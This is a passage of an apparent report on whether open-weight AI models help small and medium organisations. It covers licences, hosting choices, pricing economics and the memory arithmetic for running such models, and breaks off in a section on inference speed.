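# Do Open-Weight Models Lower Barriers for Small and Medium Organisations? Access, Hardware and Adoption

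## What open-weight models are and how a small organisation can use one

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run under the licence its developer chooses. Since 2023, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many other companies have published open-weight language models, which read and write text, free of charge. Supporters often argue that these releases make advanced AI accessible to organisations that don't own large computing infrastructure, such as a dental practice or a regional parts supplier. The question is whether this is true, and for which organisations.

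Some evidence supports this argument. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared leading open-weight models with closed models, which customers can reach only through the owner's service or the owner's partners. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

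The weights are free to download, but running them may be expensive. An organisation must find hardware that can hold the model, pay for that hardware and its electricity, and have someone keep it working. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put its size at about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, which all but rules out a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

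### Parameters, tokens and degrees of openness

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Developers count them in billions (B) or trillions (T). Open-weight models now range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Models read and write text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Companies that sell access to a model charge per million tokens, usually more for those the model writes than for those it reads.

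Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. The developer pays for training, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question, even when the model is free to download.

Open-weight and open-source models are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for others to build something similar. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases meets the data requirement. The missing detail will hardly matter to a firm that wants help drafting letters. It may matter more if a client asks what the model was trained on, because the origin of training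 data is often unclear and courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful, as *Unlocking the Weights*, from the law firm Cooley, points out.

### What the licences allow

Most small firms that want a model for their own work can find one whose licence permits it. Two standard software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let a business use, change and resell a model and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 and says it can run on consumer hardware, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. DeepSeek publishes its widely used V4-Pro under MIT.

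Larger models increasingly come with custom licence terms. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese overview of these licences, reports that the new conditions are aimed mostly at companies that run open models for paying customers. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Internal use is exempt. Alibaba set the threshold at $50 million for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, and also applied it to makers of coding and office assistants. Willison (2026) notes that the French developer Mistral has a stricter rule for its coding model Devstral 2, which companies with monthly revenue above $20 million may not use at all. Small firms are still unaffected, since a business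 with 249 staff would need annual revenue of nearly $1 million per employee to reach that limit.

Some licences do restrict small firms. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published its M2.7 model in April 2026 under terms that forbid any commercial use without prior written permission. When users objected, a MiniMax representative replied that business use was "not necessarily paid" and asked companies to get in touch. That may be a fair offer, but a firm that downloads the model for free must still wait for permission to use it commercially. Two months later, MiniMax adopted looser terms for its M3 model. A business whose product earns up to $20 million a year need only display a label and send one notice.

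A newer example is the Qwen Community License 1.0, which Alibaba's Qwen team attached to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026. Companies that sell model access or coding and office assistants need a separate licence, whatever their revenue. A five-person start-up selling a coding assistant would therefore need one, but it could use the model freely for its own bookkeeping.

Terms for hosting companies can also affect the price a small customer pays. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it and must strike a deal. Moonshot has sought up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals, according to Reuters reports summarised by 虎嗅网, and giving up that share leaves a host less room to lower its prices. When K3's weights came out in July 2026, Willison found seven companies already selling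 it, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. First-day prices are weak evidence of how competition will affect them later, but small customers got no discount at the start.

### Four ways to get the work done

An organisation can pay for a closed model by subscription or per token. It can also pay a hosting company per token to use an open-weight model (a hosted open model). Or it can run an open-weight model on processors rented from a cloud company or on its own machine. Both count as self-hosting, because the organisation looks after the model itself.

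| Way of using a model | Who owns the hardware | Who sees the data | What the organisation pays up front | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, by subscription or per token | The model's owner or a partner | The company that runs the service | Nothing, or the first month's fee | None for a chat subscription; some programming to connect other software |
| Hosted open model | The hosting company | The hosting company | Usually nothing | Some programming, and the judgement to choose a model and a host |
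| Open model on rented processors | A cloud company | The organisation, on machines in the cloud company's buildings | Little; rent runs by the hour, busy or idle | Installing, securing and updating a server |
| Open model on the organisation's own machine | The organisation | The organisation alone, if it secures the machine | The full price of the machine | Server work, plus repair and replacement of hardware |

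Using a hosted open model is much like using a closed one, because the customer sends text to another company's machines and pays for the service. The customer must accept the host's terms as well as the developer's. Databricks, for instance, forbids customers who use Kimi models on its platform from using the output to build competing models. Cooley notes that hosts may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls, though they are also one more supplier to vet.

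Starting a self-hosted model can take only two commands, but they need a machine with enough memory, and most of the work comes afterwards. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the pages for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both list one command to install a free program called vLLM and one to start the model. According to Cooley, the organisation then takes on duties including access controls, maintenance, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and compliance with breach-notification rules. It may also have no indemnity, which is a supplier's promise to cover legal claims over what the model writes. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is", without warranty of any kind.

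The downloadable model can also have fewer features than the online service of the same name. Qwen says on the page for its largest downloadable model that the version it sells online adds image input, built-in tools and room for 1 million tokens of text by default. A firm that reads a review of the online version and then downloads the weights may not get everything the reviewer tested.

### Which barriers could come down

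EU statistics define small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) by headcount, counting 10 to 49 staff as small and 50 to 249 as medium. This report uses "organisation" to include charities, clinics and schools of that size, because they face much the same difficulties.

Five barriers could keep a small organisation from using AI effectively. The first is the upfront purchase cost. The second is the running cost, either a bill for tokens or rent, electricity and wages. The third is a lack of skills, because a firm of forty may employ nobody who has managed a server. The fourth is data protection, which matters wherever staff handle patient files, client papers or trade secrets that they may not freely pass to another company. The fifth is dependence on a supplier that can raise its prices, withdraw a model or run out of capacity.

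Developers who work with these models report most of the problems on this list. Of the 1,411 whom Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed in 2026, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% upkeep, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% found the models themselves not good enough. An organisation with no developers on its staff could well find the upkeep harder than they do.

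Open weights do not lower all five barriers at once. Buying a machine to run the model costs more upfront and requires more skills, but it gives the organisation more control over its data and reduces its dependence. An organisation that uses a hosted open model needs no machine of its own, but its data still leaves its premises.

Two episodes from the summer of 2026 show how open weights can reduce dependence on a single provider. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. New customers had to wait that week, but once the weights were released on 27 July, they could use another host. On 13 August, according to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek raised its peak-hour price for output tokens from 6 to 27 yuan per million and published new V4-Pro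 weights under the MIT licence. Customers who disliked the new price could run the model themselves or look for a cheaper host, whereas with a closed model they could only have paid it or switched to a different model.

### Lower than what

For most organisations, open-weight models should be compared with closed AI services, not with having no AI at all. These organisations can already sign up for a closed service the same day, without buying a machine and with very little to learn. To lower a barrier, an open model has to improve on that.

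A hypothetical firm with 40 staff uses 10 million tokens a month and has up to ten requests running at once. This averages 250,000 tokens per person per month, or roughly 12,000 per working day, which is enough for drafting, summarising and asking questions about documents. Programmers who use AI agents to work on code would need far more. The number of simultaneous requests matters mainly if the firm hosts the model itself, because its machine must have enough capacity for the busiest minute of the day, even though it is idle at night.

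*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's price for the model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. That is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both of which are closed models. If the example firm's model reads 8 million tokens and writes 2 million in a month, the bill is $16 plus $20, or $36, compared with $72 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the firm used its own machine instead and eliminated the $36 bill, it would save $432 a year, before subtracting the cost of the machine, electricity and hours of upkeep.

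The comparison should also hold the task constant. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that firms which send every job to a top model are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, reported nearly the same accuracy from open-weight and top closed models on business tasks, using a test that DevRev designed. Both have products to sell, but it is plausible that easy tasks don't need a top model. If a modest open model can do a simple job, though, a modest closed one probably can too, and the open model should then be compared with that cheaper service.

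Some organisations must choose between an open model and no model at all. A clinic whose rules forbid it to send records to any outside company cannot use the $36 service, so a model on its own machine only has to be useful enough to justify its cost. Evidence that self-hosting is worthwhile for such a clinic would not carry over to a firm that handles ordinary correspondence, or vice versa.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

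People who say that open weights help small organisations may mean one of three things. The first is that small organisations gain by running open models themselves. Supporting this claim requires evidence that an affordable machine can run a good enough model for several people at once, that the organisation can maintain the system, and that the result beats a closed service on cost or on something else the organisation values, such as privacy.

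A different claim is that small organisations benefit from buying access to open models from hosting companies, which supply the hardware. This claim depends on price, choice of supplier and the quality of the hosts' service. It could be true even if no small firm ran its own model, so heavy use of hosted open models would not show whether self-hosting is practical.

The most ambitious claim is that open weights narrow the gap between small and large firms. Small firms could benefit a good deal without the gap narrowing, because large firms can download the same files and have more engineers to use them. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of small firms using AI rises from 20% to 30% while the share of large firms rises from 50% to 70%. Small firms are better off, but the gap has grown from 30 percentage points to 40. Testing the claim requires figures for both groups over time and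 a way to separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones, which firms of every size were adopting in the same years.

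## The economic argument that open weights widen access

The economic case for open weights starts from the fact that once a developer has paid to train a model, another copy of the files costs almost nothing. Many companies can run the same files, so competition should push the price of using the model down towards the cost of computing. Cheap open models should then limit what owners of closed models can charge. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compare the result to a commodity market in which the software is essentially free. Supporters add that users can adapt an open model, keep their data in-house and change supplier.

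### A model that someone else has paid for

No small firm could train a leading model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly. DeepSeek's own figure for the model underlying R1 was $5.6 million, but it left out earlier research, and analysts have questioned the company's cost claims. A firm of 40 people could not afford either sum, but it can download the finished model for the cost of storing it.

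However, customers of a closed model don't pay for its training up front either, because the owner spreads that cost over all of them. But the owner can add a margin to every token, and nobody else may sell the same model for less. The argument therefore depends more on whether competition lowers the price than on the free download.

The weights are also only one part of a working service. Taboga lists other parts, including software that prompts the model and handles failures, tools such as a web browser, search systems that supply current information, and guarantees about uptime and security. Without search, a downloaded model has no information about events after its training ended. Free software can fill some of these gaps, but somebody has to install and maintain it.

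### Many hosts for one model

In 2025, Nagle and Yue found 16 companies selling access to the open model DeepSeek-V3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. A host that charges well above its costs for DeepSeek-V3 risks losing customers to another host with the same model. But the number of sellers matters only if they set prices independently. The closed model Claude Sonnet 4 had five sellers, and they all charged the same price.

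Nagle and Yue also found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in prices, measured on a logarithmic scale. Model size, rather than competition, may explain some of the correlation, because small models cost less to run and more hosts have machines that can fit them.

A host can't charge less than its own costs for long, and those costs include any share of revenue it owes the developer, as with Kimi K3. The argument that open weights widen access is therefore stronger for models under the MIT or Apache licences, which don't require hosts to share revenue.

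Another objection is that hosting has large fixed costs, which favour large users. If a machine costs F dollars a month and processes q million tokens in that time, the fixed cost is F/q dollars per million tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, used to run a 70-billion-parameter model, at roughly $15,000 a month. If the example firm had that machine to itself, its 10 million tokens would cost $1,500 per million. If a hundred such firms shared it, the cost would fall to $15 per million. One small firm could choose a much cheaper machine, but it would still have few tokens to spread the cost over.

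This is a serious problem for a small firm that runs its own model, but the same economies of scale can help a firm that buys from a host. Nagle, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, compared hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux. The customer benefits from free software, and the vendor takes responsibility for uptime and security. But the customer gets a low price only if enough hosts survive to compete. If economies of scale eventually leave two or three, those hosts could keep more of the savings.

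### Pressure on the price of closed models

An organisation could benefit from open models without ever using one, because an open model can serve as its outside option, the economists' term for a buyer's best available alternative. The most a customer will pay for a closed model is the price of the open alternative, plus the value to it of the closed model's extra quality, plus the cost of switching. Suppose the open model would cost a firm $36 a month, the extra quality is worth $20 a month, and switching costs the equivalent of $10 a month. The closed model's owner can then charge up to $66. If a better open model appears at the same price and the extra quality is worth only $5, the limit falls to $51, even if the firm never switches. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes this effect in China, where DeepSeek's prices have reportedly anchored those of other models since early 2025.

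It is harder to show that open models caused particular price cuts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed developers cut prices measurably after each major open release. But closed developers also compete with one another, and their computing costs keep falling, so they might have cut prices anyway. Nagle and Yue call the pressure on prices likely rather than proven. They also found that prices within each model family barely changed between May and September 2025.

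A common objection is that closed services are already cheap for light users. Nagle and Yue provide some support for this. They calculated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because closed developers also sell inexpensive small models. However, the calculation assumes that closed prices would stay at their current level. If competition from open models is keeping those prices low, the calculation misses much of the benefit.

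*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a much larger gain. Over its sample period, the capability gap between the best model and the best open one fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In its model of how software developers choose, the narrower gap raises the open option's share from 19% to 39%. The improvement is worth either 18% or 49% of what developers spend on paid models each year, depending on which of two estimates of price sensitivity it uses. That range is wide, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

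The example firm would spend little either way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes the strongest reasoning models, at $10 to $30 per million tokens, as "prohibitively expensive" for all but the wealthiest users. At those prices, ten million tokens a month would cost $100 to $300, which a firm of 40 could probably afford. A five-person start-up whose product uses a billion tokens a month would pay $10,000 to $30,000. Lower token prices therefore matter most to small companies with heavy use, and much less to a typical office.

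### Who profits when the model is free

Free models may simply move profits to whoever owns the things needed to use them. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, call these complementary assets and include computing power, the ability to serve models, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They expect the market to stay concentrated because large technology companies control these assets, with newcomers mostly building applications on top, much as they do on smartphones. They argue from the history of other industries rather than from a formal model.

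Taboga reaches a similar conclusion about profits. Few of the organisations that buy AI services have the processors, machine-learning staff and monitoring to turn weights into a working service. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) adds that smaller companies often cannot reproduce the optimisations and large-scale computing behind the leading firms' services. Revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. This is consistent with profits moving to hardware, although demand for closed models was also growing.

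Still, a small customer can gain even when someone else earns most of the profit. Taboga points to free web-server software in the 1990s, which helped make the commercial internet possible and created demand for paid databases and cloud services. Many shops got a website without running a server. This argument is weaker when processors are scarce, because hosts then have to bid against one another for machines, and competition between them cannot bring the price of a token below the cost of the machine time it uses.

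### Adapting the model, keeping data and changing supplier

In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of what they build. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, cite the letter alongside a Hugging Face report that counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, though the count does not show how many of them work well. Most small organisations could not adapt a model well themselves, but they may be able to download one already adapted to their language or trade.

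Nagle told Eastwood that some companies wrongly fear that using an open model makes their private data public. A company can keep its data on its own servers if it hosts the model itself, but not if another provider hosts it.

Changing supplier is easiest when the model stays the same. A firm that moves from one host of DeepSeek-V3 to another keeps the same weights, so its prompts should work much as before. Moving from a closed model to an open one may mean rewriting prompts, reconnecting other software and testing everything again. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Savings on that scale can pay for a lot of engineering, but the example firm would save only $36 a month by moving from Claude Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would hardly justify a day of engineering work.

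### The June 2026 withdrawal of two closed models

Besides price, the risk of losing access to a model is a reason to want a choice of suppliers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The government cited national security after a tester got around Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor.

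The administration partly relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it four days later, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Ordinary customers had gone nearly three weeks without a service they were paying for, because of a dispute they had no part in.

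The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it probably wouldn't be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration still had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear what models the framework covers.

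A closed model runs on machines that its owner and a few partners control, so a government can stop it everywhere with an order to one company. Neither a government nor the developer can recall every downloaded copy of an open model, because the copies sit on disks in many countries. A government could still prohibit future releases, order hosts within its territory to stop hosting a model, or make using it illegal. Rozenshtein notes that export law applies more naturally to weights than to remote use of a model, and that the Biden administration briefly put certain weights on the control list.

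How much this protection is worth to a small organisation depends on its alternatives. The order covered two models, so Anthropic's customers could use its older ones or switch to OpenAI. An account with a second closed supplier would have got most of them through those weeks. Open weights offer more protection if a government restricts several suppliers at once, or if a foreign customer no longer trusts American ones. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications in such cases. The organisation has to prepare the back-up in advance, though. An account with a host costs little or nothing until the firm uses it, whereas a spare machine costs money even while it sits idle.

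### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

The argument also assumes that companies will keep giving away expensive models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. If those gains don't arrive, they may stop giving models away.

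Meta shows how quickly a company can move away from open weights. Azoulay and his co-authors thought the best hope for open AI might be a single "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that used openness to compete with its rivals. They conceded that one company's benevolence would ordinarily be "a thin reed" to rely on. In April 2026, Meta introduced its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights.

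Other developers have kept up the supply of open-weight models, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as well as the Chinese companies. Some of them profit indirectly, since free models increase demand for Nvidia's processors and Alibaba's cloud services. Companies that mainly sell models are more exposed. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1% respectively, while Alibaba's fell by 0.7%. Taboga warns that other news moved markets that week. Still, the pattern suggests that large companies with other sources of income can better afford to keep releasing weights, which would leave small users dependent on the strategies of a few of them.

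If open-weight releases stopped tomorrow, the existing models would still work, and a firm that uses one to draft letters might not notice for years. Firms that need the newest capabilities would notice much sooner, because open models are already about three months behind closed ones and would fall further behind with each closed release.

### What formal models of open release predict

Economists have begun to model when developers choose openness. Xu and colleagues consider an established developer, a later rival and one deployer, a company that builds a product on someone else's AI model. In the first period, the developer sets a high or low fee and a degree of openness, η. The deployer then chooses how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. Adaptation costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant, so a given amount of effort costs less when the model is more open.

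In the second period, the rival offers its own model at the low fee. The first developer's openness now helps the rival, because the published tools and information also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The first developer's advantage is the deployer's experience, some of which applies only to the original model. The parameter k measures how much that experience reduces later costs. The deployer stays with the first developer if kQ, the saving from its experience, is at least as large as η, the amount by which openness has helped the rival.

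The developer ends up with one of three strategies. The figures below, in arbitrary units, come from putting one set of the paper's illustrative values into its formulas.

| Strategy | Value of model-specific experience (k) | Fee | Openness (η) | Deployer's first-period effort (Q) | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 (the maximum) | 3.1 | Switches to the rival |
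| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 4.8 to 5.6 | Stays |

When experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it is fully open and charges a high fee. When experience matters somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer, and the deployer's effort falls by almost half. When experience matters a great deal, the customer will stay anyway, so the developer can be fairly open and charge a low fee.

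These incentives can make well-meant policies backfire. If a law requires full openness, a developer that would have charged a low fee may raise it, because it can no longer keep the customer. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the harm exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also applies to other models. A subsidy for using AI can also backfire, because in some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

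The economic model leaves out two things that matter for small organisations. It has no competition among hosts, because the developer is the only seller of access to its own AI model. It also has only one deployer, so it cannot be used to compare how much small and large firms gain.

Other economic models focus on developers' decisions. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how a developer chooses its degree of openness when a regulator defines what counts as open source. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, assume a winner-takes-all research race. They prove that determining whether the race has a stable pattern of all-or-nothing release decisions is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large case. Neither analysis is designed to compare small and large firms that use AI models.

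Theory alone cannot settle whether large or small organisations gain more from open weights. Suppose that running its own model costs an organisation F dollars a month in machines and staff time, but saves it s dollars on each of the q million tokens it uses a month, and that keeping its data in-house is worth v dollars a month. Self-hosting is worthwhile if sq + v is greater than F. Large firms have an advantage because their q is larger, but a small clinic with strict privacy rules may have a high enough v to make up for its lower usage. A hosted open model has a much smaller F, so firms of every size could save a similar proportion of their bills.

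The example firm would otherwise pay $36 to $72 a month for tokens, so sq cannot exceed that amount. Unless the firm values privacy or independence highly, F, including wages, would have to be lower than that for the firm to benefit. That depends on the price of a suitable machine and the hours needed to maintain it. Whether open weights narrow the gap between small and large firms depends on how many of each would benefit by this calculation.

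## Calculating the memory and speed a model needs

A machine suits a small organisation only if it has enough memory to hold the model and can generate answers fast enough for everyone using it. The organisation can estimate both memory and speed from the model's published specifications with simple arithmetic. These estimates are a minimum for memory and, with one exception, a maximum for speed.

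### Storing the weights

A processor writes text quickly only if the model's parameters sit in fast memory, because it has to read them again for every token. A byte is 8 bits, so the memory they take is:

**weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter. An 8B model then takes 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. Programs that count in GiB, which are about 7% larger, would show the same model as 14.9 GiB.

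| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 32B | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| 120B | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1T | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8T) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) considers two Nvidia graphics cards. The RTX 5090 is a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, and the A100 is a data-centre card with 80 GB. At 4 bits per weight, a 32B model fits on the RTX 5090 and a 120B model fits on the A100. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led Raschka's comparison of open-weight models, would need 18 A100s just to hold its weights.

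### How quantisation works

Quantisation means storing each parameter, or weight, in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7, while the weights are fractions of varying size. The software therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block. It multiplies each whole number by its block's scale to recover the approximate weight.

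Suppose a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.28. Ignoring signs, the largest is 0.31, so the software sets the scale to 0.31 ÷ 7, or about 0.044. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result, and stores 3, −7, 2 and 6. To approximate the original weights, it multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.13, −0.31, 0.09 and 0.27. Three of the four weights are slightly off. Only tests can show how much such errors harm the model's answers.

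The scales take up space too. If 32 weights share one 16-bit scale, it adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" format takes 4.5 bits per weight. *在本機跑 LLM 需要多少記憶體？* (hana555, 2026), a Taiwanese guide to running models locally, gives this figure for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. *LLM VRAM Calculator* (Wood) puts the same format at 4.8 bits. A 70B model takes 39 GB at 4.5 bits and 42 GB at 4.8. The calculations below use 4.8 because it is better to have a little memory left over than to run out.

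Published file sizes can be further from the formula's estimate. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, so its 8-bit version should take about 125 GB. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (Kvedaras and Rasymas, 2026) lists it at 186 GB. Parts stored at higher precision may explain some of the difference. Before buying a machine for a particular model, an organisation should look up the size of the file it would download.

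### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses about 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token.

This reduces reading and calculation but not memory use. All the experts must stay loaded because the next token may need different ones, according to the online *LLM Memory Calculator*. A model advertised as "6B active" may therefore need as much memory as any other 120B model. Several recent models are of this kind. Besides Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 6 billion active parameters, Kvedaras and Rasymas list Mistral Small 4 (119B parameters, 6.5B active) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super (120B parameters, 12B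 active).

### The memory each conversation takes

The model also needs working memory for the text in each conversation. To write the next token, each layer of the model looks back at all the earlier ones. For every earlier token it uses a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. Recalculating these each time would be slow, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Its size is:

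**cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text in parallel, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head's key or value contains.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Storing the keys and values for one token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 words, takes 10.7 GB. Ten such conversations at once take 107 GB, about three times the 35 GB needed for the model's weights at exactly 4 bits each.

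Rules of thumb can therefore mislead a buyer. The University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* adds 20% to the memory for weights to cover the model's intermediate calculations, and works out the cache separately. But its cache formula uses the model's full width (8,192 for Llama-3.3-70B) instead of the number of key-value heads times the head dimension (1,024). For the 32,768-token conversation, it would give 86 GB, eight times the correct figure. The formula suits older designs in which every head stored its own keys and values, but in Llama-3.3-70B groups of eight heads share them.

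The software company Modular suggests adding 10% to 30% to the memory needed for the weights to cover everything else, including the cache, and warns that long texts may need much more. Ten long conversations with Llama-3.3-70B would require adding over 300%.

Pan and colleagues make a more consequential omission, because their hardware list counts only the memory that each model's 8-bit weights take. They put a 32B model on a 32 GB card, which leaves no room for a conversation, and Llama-3.3-70B on one 80 GB card, which leaves 10 GB, slightly less than one long conversation takes. Their machines for small firms would need more memory, or weights in fewer bits, to work as described.

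### How the designs of 2026 shrink the cache

Developers have several ways to store less per token. One is to compress the keys and values in each layer into a shorter list of numbers. Llama-3.3-70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, while many DeepSeek and Kimi models use a compressed form, described by Kvedaras and Rasymas, that stores 576.

Another way is to replace most of the layers that look back at every token with layers that keep a summary of the same size however long the text is. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 36 of these summary layers and 12 that store data for each token. Its cache takes a fixed 0.12 GB per conversation, plus about 25 KB per token.

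Kimi K3 uses both methods. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million tokens take about 24 GiB of memory in Kimi K3, compared with 2.5 TiB in a conventional model of the same depth and width. The estimate relies on assumed dimensions for some layers. The paper also shows that below about 8,000 tokens, the fixed summary is larger than the growing part of the cache, so the design saves much less memory on a short email than on a very long text.

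DeepSeek-AI (2026) shrank the cache further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* by sharing one cache across several layers and storing it in 4-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model. Each layer also keeps a separate small cache for the most recent text, which doesn't grow with the length of the conversation.

| Model | Cache per token | One conversation of 32,768 tokens |
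|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 328 KB | 10.7 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 147 KB | 4.8 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125B) | 25 KB | 0.9 GB, with the fixed part |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552B) | 0.9 KB | 0.03 GB, without the recent-text cache |

A model with a small cache can still need a lot of memory for its weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, which take 276 GB at 4 bits, and another 196 billion in a separate memory component. The smaller cache greatly benefits a hosting company that serves thousands of conversations on one group of machines, but an organisation with one graphics card cannot load the model at all. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is more relevant to small organisations because its weights come closer to fitting on a machine they might buy.

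### How fast one person gets an answer

A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the processor must read all the active weights from memory, but it does very little calculation with each one. An online reference card called *Models* puts it at about one operation per byte when few people are using the model. Modern processors can calculate far faster than that, so they spend most of the time waiting for data. The speed limit for one user is therefore:

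**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

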